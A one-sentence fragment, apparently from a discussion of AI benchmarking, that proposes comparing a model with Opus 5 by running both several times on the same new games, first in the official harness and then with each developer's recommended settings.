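A fair comparison with Opus 5 would run both models several times on the same new games, first in the official harness and then with each developer's recommended settings.
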